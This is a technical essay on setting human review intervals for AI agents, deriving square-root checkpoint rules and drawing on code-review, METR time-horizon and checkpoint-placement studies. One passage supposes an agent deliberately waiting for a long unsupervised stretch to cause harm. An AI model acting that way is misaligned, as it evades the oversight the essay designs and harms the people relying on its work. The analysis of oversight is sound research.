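In Lijo's model of checking, a reviewer who spends V minutes has a 1 − e^(−V/κ) chance of finding an error if one is present, where κ is the average time it takes to find. If κ is 5 minutes, the reviewer finds 63% of errors in five minutes and 86% in ten. If doubling the length of the work also doubles κ, the reviewer has to spend twice as long for the same catch rate, and v is constant. If κ more than doubles, for example because the reviewer has to compare distant parts of the work, v rises with length.

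Older studies of human-written code give some reason to expect that. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises earlier findings that reviewers of large changes detect fewer defects and write less useful comments. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) found that, in the Chromium OS project, the number of directories a change touched was the best predictor of whether reviewers missed a security flaw. Reviewers were also more likely to find a flaw when the review took longer.

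In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 pull requests and found that each additional file lowered the odds of a given file receiving a comment by about 8.7%. If that rate holds throughout, a file in a 20-file request has about a quarter of the odds of one in a 5-file request. Files from requests of around ten files were the least likely to need a later bug fix, while those from very small and very large requests were more likely to need one. The researchers suggest that a very small change may not give the reviewer enough context. If they are right, half-hour handoffs would require some of the rereading that the simple formula leaves out. But the differences were modest, and more than half of all files later needed a fix, so this is a crude measure of what reviewers missed.

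Tracing an error through a long run is difficult. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), computer science students searched failed agent runs for the step where things first went wrong. When two of them independently examined the same run, they named the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of cases their answers were more than 20 steps apart. The study didn't include a comparison with short runs, so it doesn't show how much harder length made the search.

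Recent data on AI-written code suggests that reviewers respond to more work partly by reading less of it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one software company. AI-written requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than others of the same size, though this time again includes waiting. During the study, the share of requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. In open-source AI projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human comments per thousand changed lines had dropped by roughly half since early 2024. People can read carefully without commenting, so neither figure proves they read less. However, developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) attributed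 shallow or missed reviews to the volume of requests, among other causes.

*We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI*, a software team's blog post, reports that the team's average pull request grew from 232 to 817 lines after it adopted AI tools, and that the team now catches fewer bugs. The post cites a study by SmartBear and Cisco that advised staying under 200 lines.

A low measured v could therefore mean that the work is easy to check, or that reviewers trust the agent and skim. Lijo tested the effect of trust on AI reviewers, which checked short financial briefs containing nine figures each. When Lijo told them that 3% of the drafts had an error and the true rate was 30%, they looked up about seven fewer figures per brief than reviewers who knew the true rate, which would have lowered their measured v. They also let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, while the reviewers who knew the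 true rate missed none.

If careful reading does get slower with length, the extra time can go into the formula as a term wL² for each review. The total becomes

HF/L + vH + wHL

The new term grows with the interval, so total review time is now lowest at a particular length, L = √(F/w), even if errors are ignored. Suppose eight hours of invoicing work takes 48 minutes to read properly instead of 24. Then w is 24/64 = 0.375 minutes per squared hour, and an interval of about 6.3 hours minimizes total review time. A single review at hour 40 would take over 12 hours instead of 2.25.

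None of these studies measured w. A team can estimate it by planting a few known errors in stretches of different lengths and timing the reviews. If review time rises in a straight line with length, and reviewers find the same share of the errors in long stretches as in short ones, w is close to zero over that range. If the times stay on the line but reviewers find a smaller share in long stretches, the line underestimates how long an equally thorough review would take, and the team should use it only up to the length at which the catch rate begins to fall.

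## Calculating a first interval from error rate and review cost

Review time alone favours long intervals, while rework favours short ones. The lowest-cost interval balances the two.

Computer engineers faced a similar problem with programs that run for days. Such a program saves its state periodically so that it can resume from the last save after a crash. Saving more often takes more time but reduces the work lost in each crash. In *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974), Young showed that the best gap between saves is roughly the square root of 2 × the time a save takes × the mean time between failures. On an IBM 360/50 that Young knew, a save took 15 seconds and failures came about 14.7 hours apart, so the best gap was 21 minutes.

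### The square-root rule

The same reasoning applies to reviews, with the fixed review cost F in place of the time to save. One review every L hours costs F/L per agent hour. Errors occur once every M hours on average and are equally likely at any point between two reviews. An average error therefore comes halfway through, and the agent spends the remaining L/2 hours building on it. That makes L/2M hours of rework per agent hour. The total overhead per agent hour is

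C(L) = F/L + L/2M

Lengthening the interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where the slope is zero:

−F/L² + 1/2M = 0, so L* = √(2FM)

F has to be in hours, like L and M. On the invoicing job, F is 0.25 hours and M is 8 hours, so L* = √(2 × 0.25 × 8) = 2 hours. The table shows the overhead for the whole 40-hour job, counting an hour of human time and an hour of agent time as equal for now.

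| Checkpoint interval | Fixed review time (hours) | Rework (hours) | Total (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 20 | 1.25 | 21.25 |
| 1 hour | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 hours | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 hours | 2.5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 8 hours | 1.25 | 20 | 21.25 |

At the best interval, L*, the two costs are equal, and their total rises slowly on either side. An interval that is x times too long or too short multiplies the minimum total by (x + 1/x)/2, so missing L* by a factor of two raises the total by 25%. L* depends on the square root of M, so an estimate of M that is wrong by a factor of four makes the interval wrong by only a factor of two.

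The per-item reading time v doesn't appear in the rule because total reading time barely depends on the interval. If careful reading slows as stretches get longer, including the extra reading term from the previous section, with w = 0.375 minutes per squared hour, lowers L* from 2 hours to 1.9.

### When errors come close together

The rule is an approximation that works when L is much shorter than M. It treats rework as proportional to the interval and ignores both errors in the redone work and the extra reviews that work needs.

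A fuller calculation starts from the sound work in each stretch. An agent that works for L hours produces, on average, M(1 − e^(−L/M)) hours of work before its first error. If the reviewer keeps that part and a new agent continues from there, each sound hour costs

(L + F) / [M(1 − e^(−L/M))]

With a 2-hour interval, the overhead on the invoicing job is 10.9 hours instead of 10. With an 8-hour interval, where L equals M, it is 25.3 hours instead of 21.25. The best interval falls only slightly, from 2 hours to 1.9.

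On a harder job with an error every hour, the square-root rule gives an interval of 42 minutes and a total overhead of 28 hours, while the fuller calculation gives 38 minutes and 35 hours. When errors are this frequent, the rule still gives a usable interval but underestimates the overhead by a fifth.

Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, tested the same limits for computer crashes by simulating a 500-hour program, up to 10,000 times for each case, with saves that took 5 minutes. The simple model worked well when crashes came 24 hours apart. At 6 hours its estimate of the running time had begun to drift, although its interval was still reasonable. At 15 minutes it failed completely. Daly's refined formula stayed accurate throughout. In the notation used here it is

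L* = √(2FM) × [1 + ⅓√(F/2M) + F/18M] − F

as long as F is less than 2M. For the invoicing job it gives 1.84 hours, about ten minutes less than the simple rule, and nobody knows F or M well enough for ten minutes to matter.

### From crashes to mistakes

Young assumed that someone notices a failure almost as soon as it happens, as with a crash. An agent that picks the wrong rounding rule keeps working, and no one notices the error until the next review. The factor of one half in the rework term therefore holds only if the reviewer can find where the work went wrong and keep everything before that point.

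A reviewer who can't find that point has to go back to the last approved state and lose all the work since. Rework then doubles to L/M per agent hour, and the best interval becomes √(FM), or 1.4 hours on the invoicing job. Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, in *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, derive this formula for silent errors, which corrupt a computation without stopping it. Many reviews will probably fall between the two cases, since even careful readers often disagree about where a long run first went wrong. An interval between 1.4 and 2 hours covers both. If the reviewer misses the error, the loss is greater because the next agent builds on it.

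Each error also takes time to explain and correct. If that takes the reviewer 15 minutes, the five errors expected on the invoicing job add 75 minutes, whatever the review interval. Similarly, Daly found that the time a computer needs to restart lengthens the run but does not change the best interval between saves.

An hour of a reviewer's time usually costs more than an hour of an agent's. Let p be the number of agent hours that one human hour is worth. The overhead, in agent hours, is then pF/L + L/2M, and

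L* = √(2pFM)

If p is 4, the best interval on the invoicing job doubles to 4 hours. The job then needs 2.5 hours of fixed review time, worth 10 agent hours, and 10 hours of rework, for a total of 20 agent hours. With two-hour intervals, the total would be 25. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues describe a parallel in supercomputing, where the interval that minimizes energy use differs from the one that minimizes running time because saving and computing draw different amounts of power.

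A high p can push L* up to M or beyond, where the square-root rule no longer holds. At p = 25, the rule gives 10 hours, while the fuller calculation, with pF in place of F, gives 8.3. Rework also delays the job, so p should reflect more than wages and computing bills. A team with a tight deadline and a reviewer standing by might value an agent hour above a human hour, and at p = 1/4 the interval falls to 1 hour.

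When reviewers are slow to respond, a deadline lengthens the interval instead. If each checkpoint adds five hours of waiting and the team cares only about the finishing date, the fixed time per checkpoint rises from 15 minutes to 5¼ hours, and the fuller calculation gives an interval of 7.7 hours. A faster reviewer would allow much shorter intervals without delaying the job.

### The price of a cap

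A team can use the formula to calculate the cost of setting a limit on episode length that is shorter than L*, but not to decide whether a limit is worth having.

Suppose the team decides, because of how far ahead an agent might plan, that no episode on the invoicing job may last longer than 30 minutes. Compared with 2-hour intervals, the cap adds 15 hours of human time and saves 3.75 hours of agent time. For a cap of Lc hours in general,

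added review time = HF(1/Lc − 1/L*)

rework saved = H(L* − Lc)/2M

The net time lost to the cap rises as agents improve. If M grew from 8 hours to 32, the uncapped interval would be 4 hours, and the same 30-minute cap would add 17.5 hours of review and save only 2.2 hours of rework.

### Harm that rework cannot undo

The rule assumes that the only loss from an error is the time needed to redo the work. That is reasonable for a program in a test environment but wrong for an agent whose mistakes reach customers, because redoing the work does not undo what has already happened.

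Some harm grows for as long as an error goes unnoticed. Suppose the invoicing program is already in use while the agent changes it, and each hour that a wrong tax amount stays live causes damage worth b agent hours in refunds and complaints. An average error stays live for L/2 hours, so the overhead becomes F/L + (1 + b)L/2M, and

L* = √(2FM/(1 + b))

With b = 3, the interval falls from 2 hours to 1 hour, and with b = 15, it falls to 30 minutes. Both values of b are invented, but a team can roughly estimate its own from past incidents.

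Other errors do all their harm at once, as when an agent sends money to the wrong account. If such an error costs D, it adds D/M to the cost of every agent hour whatever the review interval is, so D does not affect the calculated interval. A permission prompt or restricted access would stop the payment, but reviewing finished work more often would not.

The rule also assumes that errors are accidental and random. An agent that deliberately waited for a long unsupervised stretch to cause harm would not do so at a steady rate, and measuring M in short stretches would not reveal the risk. This is another reason to set the limit on episode length separately.

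### Estimating M from a team's own records

The most direct way to estimate M is to run the agent on similar jobs and divide its working time by the number of errors that later work inherited. Five such errors in 40 hours give M = 8 hours. If errors occur at random, a count of five is compatible with an M of about 3.4 to 25 hours at the 95% confidence level. The best interval is then between 1.3 and 3.5 hours, and a team that chose 2 hours would lose at most 16% more time than the minimum.

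Bautista-Gomez and colleagues describe two ways to start without a reliable estimate. A team can guess M, halve the guess if a failure comes before the first save, and double it after several intervals without a failure. Or it can adjust the interval until saves and rework take the same total time, because the two are equal at the best interval. For reviews, the team would compare a month's hours of fixed review time with that month's hours of redone agent work, weighted by p. If the review total is larger, the interval should be longer.

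Careless reviewing can make the interval too long under both methods. Errors that reviewers miss aren't recorded as rework, so the agent looks more reliable than it is. The count should therefore include errors found later, each assigned to the stretch that produced it.

### Estimating M from published time horizons

A team without records can start from tests by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents. METR gives agents software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in skilled-human time, at which it has a 50% success rate.

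Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model that turns this horizon into an error rate. The agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains, as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The probability of completing a task of length t is then e^(−t/M). At the 50% horizon, T₅₀, this equals one half, so

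M = T₅₀/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × T₅₀

An M of 8 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 5.5 hours. In this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. The horizon for 80% success is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the horizon for 99% success is about a seventieth.

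The first of those ratios roughly matched the data. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model long superseded, METR originally reported horizons of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25, compared with the predicted 0.32. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites METR's March 2026 figures for the same model, about 55 and 20 minutes, which give a ratio of 0.36.

An M calculated this way is in hours of skilled-human work, but L is in hours of agent running time. If an agent does u hours of human work in each hour it runs,

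M in agent hours = T₅₀/(u ln 2)

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours in METR's latest results. That makes M about 39 hours of human work. For an agent that works five times as fast as a person, M is 7.8 agent hours, close to the value assumed for the invoicing job. A team that forgot to convert human hours to agent hours would set an interval of 4.4 hours instead of 2. The agent's speed can differ greatly between tasks. In the GDPval example from the previous section, GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as an expert, and at that speed M would be only 26 minutes.

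METR's tasks also differ from most paid work. Ord notes that the original set had only tasks that a program could score, with generous resources and no interaction with other agents. Task failures also don't correspond exactly to errors that later work inherits, because one failed run may contain several such errors, and a run that passes may contain one that the scoring did not test for.

The horizons are uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The best checkpoint interval, L*, is 3.5 times as long at the top of that range as at the bottom. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that if the human task times were systematically off by as much as people usually differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. That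 would change L* by a factor of about 1.5, which is tolerable for a first guess.

An M taken from long tasks is also a poor guide to very short intervals. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AI than shorter ones, whereas a constant error rate per minute would make a 30-minute task far riskier than a 2-minute one.

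### Whether the error rate stays constant

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a Weibull distribution, a more flexible curve whose shape parameter k is 1 when the failure rate is constant, below 1 when it falls and above 1 when it rises. Estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, and k was about 0.37 for humans. If that is right, agents fail more often on short tasks and less often on long ones than the half-life model predicts.

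But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of 1 hour and the other half 10 hours. In the first hour, 28% of all runs fail, while in the sixth hour only about 9% of the surviving runs do. The failure rate seems to fall because most runs on the hard tasks have already failed, even though the rate is constant within each task. Ord had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

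Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that METR's curves cannot show whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task, and looked at repeated runs of the same task instead. If the rate is constant, an agent is exactly as likely to succeed in both of two runs of a one-hour task as in one run of a two-hour task of the same kind. If the rate falls during a task, the single long run is more likely to succeed than the pair, because its second hour is safer than its first. The reverse is true if the rate rises.

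Zhao found no model for which the data showed a falling rate. For all five of the strongest models in METR's earlier data release, comparisons between runs from different batches pointed to a rising rate. The evidence from the later release was weaker. Three of the five models that allowed the comparison pointed the same way, but none of the ten strongest did when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The results also depend on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. The apparent rise may only mean that a task's difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time it takes a person.

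Experiments that score each step are more direct. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which models that answered without first reasoning at length were more likely to make errors after earlier ones. When Qwen3 reasoned first, its accuracy stayed fairly stable up to the hundredth turn.

The disagreement matters less for the interval than for the cost. Suppose each fresh agent starts at the beginning of the Weibull curve, and let s be the curve's time scale. The same approximation as before then gives

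L* = [F(k + 1)sᵏ/k]^(1/(k + 1))

which reduces to √(2FM) when k = 1 and s = M. If the 50% horizon stays at 5.5 agent hours, the best interval on the invoicing job is 1.9 hours for k = 0.6 and 2.3 hours for k = 1.5. The total overhead, however, is 14.4 hours in the first case and 7.3 in the second. With a falling rate, every handoff brings back the risky opening phase, whereas with a rising rate it replaces an agent just as errors become more likely.

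A constant rate is therefore good enough for a first interval. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues report that computer failures also often follow Weibull curves, but that equal intervals based on the average time between failures still seem to work well in many settings.

### How fast the interval would grow

Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If M grows at the same rate, L* grows by a factor of √2 in that time and doubles about every 7.2 months. The 7.2-month figure is inferred from the square-root rule, not reported by METR. By this estimate, a team that now reviews the invoicing agent every 2 hours would minimize its costs by moving to 4-hour intervals in about seven months and 8-hour intervals in a little over fourteen.

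The inference assumes that agents don't get faster. If an agent's horizon and speed both double, M stays the same in agent hours and so does L*. The inference also assumes that the work stays the same, but a team with a better agent may well give it harder jobs.

### When the agent itself changes

A measured M can go out of date. A supplier may change a model without changing its name, engineers may edit its instructions, and users may start to bring different tasks. A firm therefore needs to re-evaluate its agents from time to time, and Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, derive an interval for that:

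h* = √(2c/κq)

Here h* is the best number of weeks between evaluations, and c is the cost of one evaluation, in which people score a batch of the agent's past sessions. The agent's reliability drifts in ways that the firm can't explain from its own records, and q is the variance this drift adds each week. The weight κ (kappa) is the expected weekly loss, in money, for each unit of variance in the firm's estimate of reliability.

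The derivation follows the same pattern as the one for reviews. Evaluations take c/h staff hours per week. Uncertainty grows between evaluations and averages qh/2, so the average weekly loss from it is κqh/2. The sum is lowest at h*, provided each evaluation covers enough sessions for the sampling error to be small compared with the drift. If an evaluation takes 18 staff hours and the weekly loss from uncertainty grows by the equivalent of 4 staff hours each week (κq = 4), the firm should evaluate every 3 weeks.

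Zhang and Esposito trace this logic to Duncan's 1956 work on the economics of control charts, on which a factory plots samples of its output to see whether a machine has gone out of adjustment. Duncan modeled a process that shifts suddenly, while Zhang and Esposito model one that drifts.

One study of an AI agent that conducts job interviews used 2,611 scored recordings from March to August 2026. After about five weeks, uncertainty about the agent's reliability had grown as large as the biggest change observed around any update. The study describes this five-week estimate as imprecise because it rests on a few abrupt shifts, and the estimate would not carry over to a coding agent in any case.

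The formula sets how often to evaluate an agent across many jobs, not how often to review its work within each job. An evaluation affects the review schedule only by changing the estimate of M, the mean time between errors. If an evaluation shows that the invoicing agent now makes errors twice as often, M falls from 8 hours to 4, and the checkpoint interval should fall from 2 hours to about 1.4.

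## Placing checkpoints within a job

A calculated interval determines how many reviews a job gets but not when they happen. With 20 reviews on the invoicing job, the obvious arrangement is one every two hours. A reviewer could also check often at the start and rarely later, or check when the work shows signs of trouble.

Equal gaps between checkpoints usually work best when every hour of work carries the same risk and every review takes the same effort. A stretch of L hours loses about L²/2M hours to rework, so lengthening one of two equal stretches adds more rework than shortening the other removes. On the invoicing job, two 2-hour stretches lose 30 minutes in total, while a 1-hour stretch followed by a 3-hour one loses 37.5 minutes. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, build equal spacing into their version of the square-root rule. They tested it with GPT-6 Astra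 on 16-step chains of arithmetic, using an automatic check that never erred. At each of three prices for a check, the interval they predicted to be cheapest was also the cheapest they measured.

Small departures from equal spacing add little rework. Moving one checkpoint by δ hours adds δ²/M hours of rework, so a half-hour shift on the invoicing job adds less than two minutes. A team can therefore wait for a natural break, such as a finished module with passing tests. Larger shifts need a better reason because the added rework grows with the square of the shift.

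### Steps that differ in risk

One possible reason is that some parts of a job are riskier than others. Zhou and colleagues modeled this case using the four stages of review they had observed: confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo.

In the model, a job has N steps, and the agent gets step i right with probability pᵢ. One wrong step makes everything after it wrong, and nobody finds out until a person checks. Suppose the person has approved the work up to step i and will next check after step j. The expected time to finish the job from there is

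T[i, j] = c + P·T(j) + Σ Qₘ [Dₘ + Rₘ + T(m − 1)]

where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j, and

- c is the time the check takes;
- P is the probability that all the steps since the last check are right, which is pᵢ₊₁ × … × pⱼ;
- Qₘ is the probability that step m is the first wrong one, which is pᵢ₊₁ × … × pₘ₋₁ × (1 − pₘ);
- Dₘ is the time to inspect steps i + 1 to m one by one until the error turns up;
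- Rₘ is the time the agent takes to redo steps m to j;
- T(j) is the shortest expected time from an approved step j to the end, with the best choice of later checks.

If the check finds nothing wrong, the person continues from step j. If the first error was at step m, the person spends time on diagnosis and rework and continues from step m − 1, the last step known to be right. The formula leaves out the time spent explaining the correction, which doesn't depend on where the checks are.

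Since each T depends on later ones, the solution starts at the end of the job, where a check is required, and works backwards. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with five steps whose success probabilities are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time.

Begin with steps 1 to 4 approved. Only step 5 remains, and the check after it takes 1 unit. With probability 0.15 the step is wrong, in which case the person spends 1 unit inspecting it and 1 unit waiting for the agent to redo it, and then faces the same situation again. So

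T(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + T(4)), which gives T(4) = 1.53

Now go back one step. With steps 1 to 3 approved, the person could check after step 4 and again after step 5, for an expected 2.96 units, or check only after step 5, for 2.39 units. The single check is better. Repeating the comparison back to the start gives these expected times, assuming the best choices afterwards:

| First check after | Expected time (units) |
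|---|---|
| Step 1 | 7.7 |
| Step 2 | 7.5 |
| Step 3 | 7.9 |
| Step 4 | 8.4 |
| Step 5 | 8.9 |

The best plan has one check after step 2, covering the two unreliable steps, and another after step 5, covering the three reliable ones. The plan also specifies what to do after a rejection. For example, if the first check shows that step 1 was right and step 2 was wrong, the next check should come after step 3.

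The same idea applies when gaps are measured in hours. Suppose a team knows that four of the five errors expected on the invoicing job fall in the first 8 hours. M is then 2 hours in that part and 32 hours in the rest, so the square-root rule gives 1-hour gaps followed by 4-hour gaps. The overhead falls from 10 hours to 8, with 16 reviews instead of 20. But if only two of the five errors fall in the first 8 hours, the best uneven schedule saves about 15 minutes. Uneven gaps are therefore worthwhile only when risk is very uneven.

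In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, too, getting the number of checks roughly right mattered more than placing each one perfectly. They compared their schedules with randomly placed checks, running each schedule 5,000 times. Too few or too many checks added a lot of time, but the modelled schedule did only slightly better than random placement at the best frequency.

### The study with 48 people

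Zhou and colleagues then tested their schedules on 48 people from a university community. The participants supervised simulated agents, which let the researchers fix the agents' speed and plant the errors. Each person did each type of task twice, once with the modelled checks and once with a single check at the end. The error was in the same position both times.

| Task | Steps | Accuracy per step | Time saved by modelled checks |
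|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a shopping cart | 8 | 87.5% | 17.44% |
| Editing an image | 12 | 91% | 7.46% |
| Playing the cooking game Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 15.64% |

On average, a task took 264.70 seconds with one check at the end and 228.86 seconds with the modelled checks, 13.54% less. People confirmed results more often with the modelled checks, but each confirmation took 38% less time because there was less to look at. They also spent 17% less time on diagnosis and 22% less waiting for work to be redone. Of the 48 people, 39 (81%) said they preferred the intermediate checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks had disrupted their work.

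Intermediate checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, they increased the time by 4.5%.

The 29% figure is a good argument for having intermediate checkpoints, but not for placing them near the start of a job. With a single check at the end, an early error spoils nearly the whole job. With a checkpoint every two hours, an error in hour 1 or hour 35 spoils at most the rest of its two-hour stretch, provided the reviewer catches it.

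The study has other limits. The tasks lasted about four minutes, so nobody had to recall a job after hours away from it. The comparisons used tasks with a planted error, but at these accuracies about a third of runs would have none, and extra checks on those runs only take time. The study also counted lost time as the only harm, so it treated an order for the wrong item the same as a deleted file. Finally, it compared the modelled positions only with a single check at the end, so it can't show whether they are better than the same number of equally spaced checks.

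The model also assumes that a person who checks will find the error. In the researchers' earlier study of eight people, participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials.

### Whether errors come early

Failed runs often seem to go wrong early. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs back to where the trouble began and found that 71 had gone wrong in the first three of seven phases. The pattern depends on the work, however. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) examined agents that search for information and write up the results, and found that the first errors in failed runs clustered in the earliest and latest parts.

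Counting only first errors also exaggerates the early risk, because it leaves out later ones. If the invoicing agent worked for 40 hours without review and averaged one error per 8 hours, its first error would fall in the first 8 hours in 63% of runs, even though every hour is equally risky. A team should count every error that carries into later work, then divide the count for each part of the job by the hours worked in that part.

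The record of an error should name only the stretch of the job it came from, because people are poor at finding the exact step. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted failed coding runs from many intermediate points and measured how often the agent could still succeed, which showed where each run had been lost. A person with a software background then looked for the first mistake in each of 30 runs. They picked the point where the chance of success had dropped most in only 2 runs, picked a point after the task was already lost in 10, and saw no mistake in 7.

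An early check is useful even if the error rate is constant, because the agent may have misunderstood the job from the start. Zhou and colleagues note that early errors often come from poorly communicated goals rather than faulty execution, and they suggest having the agent present a plan before it begins.

The cost of a misunderstanding is easy to add to the calculation. Let q be the probability that the agent starts on the wrong job. All the work before the first checkpoint is then wasted, so a first gap of g hours costs an extra qg hours on average. The best first gap is

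g = L* − qM

On the invoicing job, L* is 2 hours and M is 8. If q is 10%, the first checkpoint should come after 1.2 hours. If q reaches 25%, the formula gives zero, so the person should review the plan before the agent does any work. The later gaps between checkpoints stay at 2 hours.

### The case for widening gaps

Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, argue for placing checkpoints close together at the start of a job and further apart as it goes on. Their model describes a different kind of error from the wrong rounding rule. The agent only partly knows what finished product the person has in mind, and its work drifts away from that product between reviews.

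The agent builds the product in T stages, and the person reviews it after K of them. The aim is to choose the review stages s₁ to s_K that minimise the loss

J = E[Σ (wₜ − zₜ)²] + Σ c(sₖ)

Here wₜ is the final version of stage t, zₜ is what the person wanted from that stage, and c(sₖ) is the cost of a review after stage sₖ. The first term measures how far the product is from what the person wanted, and the second adds up the review costs.

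The result rests on these assumptions:

- The expected error in new work grows with the number of stages since the last review, and depends on nothing else.
- A later review cuts the error in the stages it covers to a fixed fraction κ of its former size.
- What the person wants from later stages doesn't depend on the drafts the agent produces between reviews.
- A review costs more the later it comes, because the person inspects everything built so far.

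From these, Luo and Ding prove that the best gaps never shrink. If g₀ is the gap before the first review, g₁ the gap before the second and so on, then

g₀ ≤ g₁ ≤ … ≤ g₍K₋₁₎

The theorem doesn't restrict the stretch after the last review. The paper also proves that if the cost of reviewing rises steeply enough, one of the K reviews should follow each of the first K stages.

The gaps between reviews widen over the job because each review takes more work the later it comes. Adding a stage before the first review postpones all K reviews, while adding one just before the last postpones only that one, so long gaps add the least work late in the job.

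### A small case

For practical use, Luo and Ding give an algorithm for the case where error and review cost both grow in a straight line. It needs κ and a ratio η, which is the extra cost of holding a review one stage later divided by the uncertainty that each stage adds. The algorithm starts with one stage in each gap and none in the unreviewed tail. It then hands out the remaining stages one at a time, always to the place where one more stage adds least to the loss. The price of adding a stage to gap j is

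κ(gⱼ + 1) + η(K − j)

and the price of adding one to the tail is its current length plus 1.

Take ten stages and three reviews, with κ = 0.2 and η = 0.4. Seven stages remain to hand out.

| Stage handed out | First gap | Second gap | Third gap | Tail | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Third gap |
| 2nd | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Third gap |
| 3rd | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | Tail |
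| 4th | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 | Second gap |
| 5th | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | Third gap |
| 6th | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.0 | Second gap |
| 7th | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 | Third gap |

Ties can be broken either way. The final gaps are 1, 3 and 5 stages, so the reviews come after stages 1, 4 and 9, with one stage left after the last review.

If η is zero, a late review costs no more than an early one. The three gaps then start at the same cost, and the algorithm fills them evenly. This gives two gaps of 3 stages and one of 4, for example with reviews after stages 3, 6 and 10. Luo and Ding prove that without the review costs, the best gaps always differ by at most one stage.

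They explain the principle partly by saying that early reviews narrow down what the agent might do. That may well be true, but the proof doesn't use it, since the first assumption is that a review is equally useful at any stage. In the proof, the gaps between reviews widen only because later reviews take more work.

### The two experiments

Luo and Ding compared five schedules with three reviews each, plus one with no review, on two kinds of task. In the first, an agent wrote the related-work sections of 40 research papers, one paragraph at a time, from each paper's title and abstract. In the second, an agent built ten web pages, each in ten sections, from a short prompt.

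A language model stood in for the human reviewer and had access to the real related-work section or to a document describing the intended page. The same model, in a separate call, scored the finished products from 1 to 10. The table gives the mean quality with its standard error, followed by the review load. For the papers, the load is the number of tokens the reviewer read. For the web pages, it is the sum of the stage numbers at which reviews took place.

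| Reviews after stages | Papers: quality | Papers: cost | Web pages: quality | Web pages: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 ± 0.16 | 0 | 4.36 ± 0.28 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 ± 0.18 | 511 | 6.21 ± 0.30 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 ± 0.12 | 819 | 7.74 ± 0.21 | 10 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 ± 0.18 | 1,122 | 7.04 ± 0.23 | 14 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 ± 0.13 | 1,180 | 7.56 ± 0.20 | 15 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 ± 0.12 | 1,797 | 6.58 ± 0.26 | 24 |

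For the papers, every schedule that included reviews raised quality by about a point, and the differences between those schedules were within the error bars. Even a schedule with three reviews bunched near the end did as well as the rest.

Differences were clearer for the web pages, where spreading the reviews out worked better than bunching them at either end. But the nearly even schedule (2, 5, 8) scored about the same as the better widening schedule (1, 3, 6) and higher than the other (1, 4, 9). If widening the gaps improved quality, both widening schedules should have scored well.

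The widening schedules mostly help by reducing review load, and much of that reduction follows from how the researchers measured it. A review after section 8 of a web page counts as 8, even if the reviewer has already approved the first five sections. The schedules with the lowest load also leave more work unreviewed. With reviews after sections 1, 3 and 6, nobody looks at the last four sections of the page.

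*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) offers a rough comparison from a longer process, in which agents plan a study, run the experiments and write a paper. The researchers tried seven patterns of human input on ten topics, including three patterns with three interventions each. Spreading the interventions from literature screening to the final quality review produced acceptable papers on five topics. Placing all three before the experiments produced acceptable papers on three topics, as did placing all three after them. Early input made the experiments feasible, and late input stopped the papers from claiming more than the results supported, so neither could replace the other.

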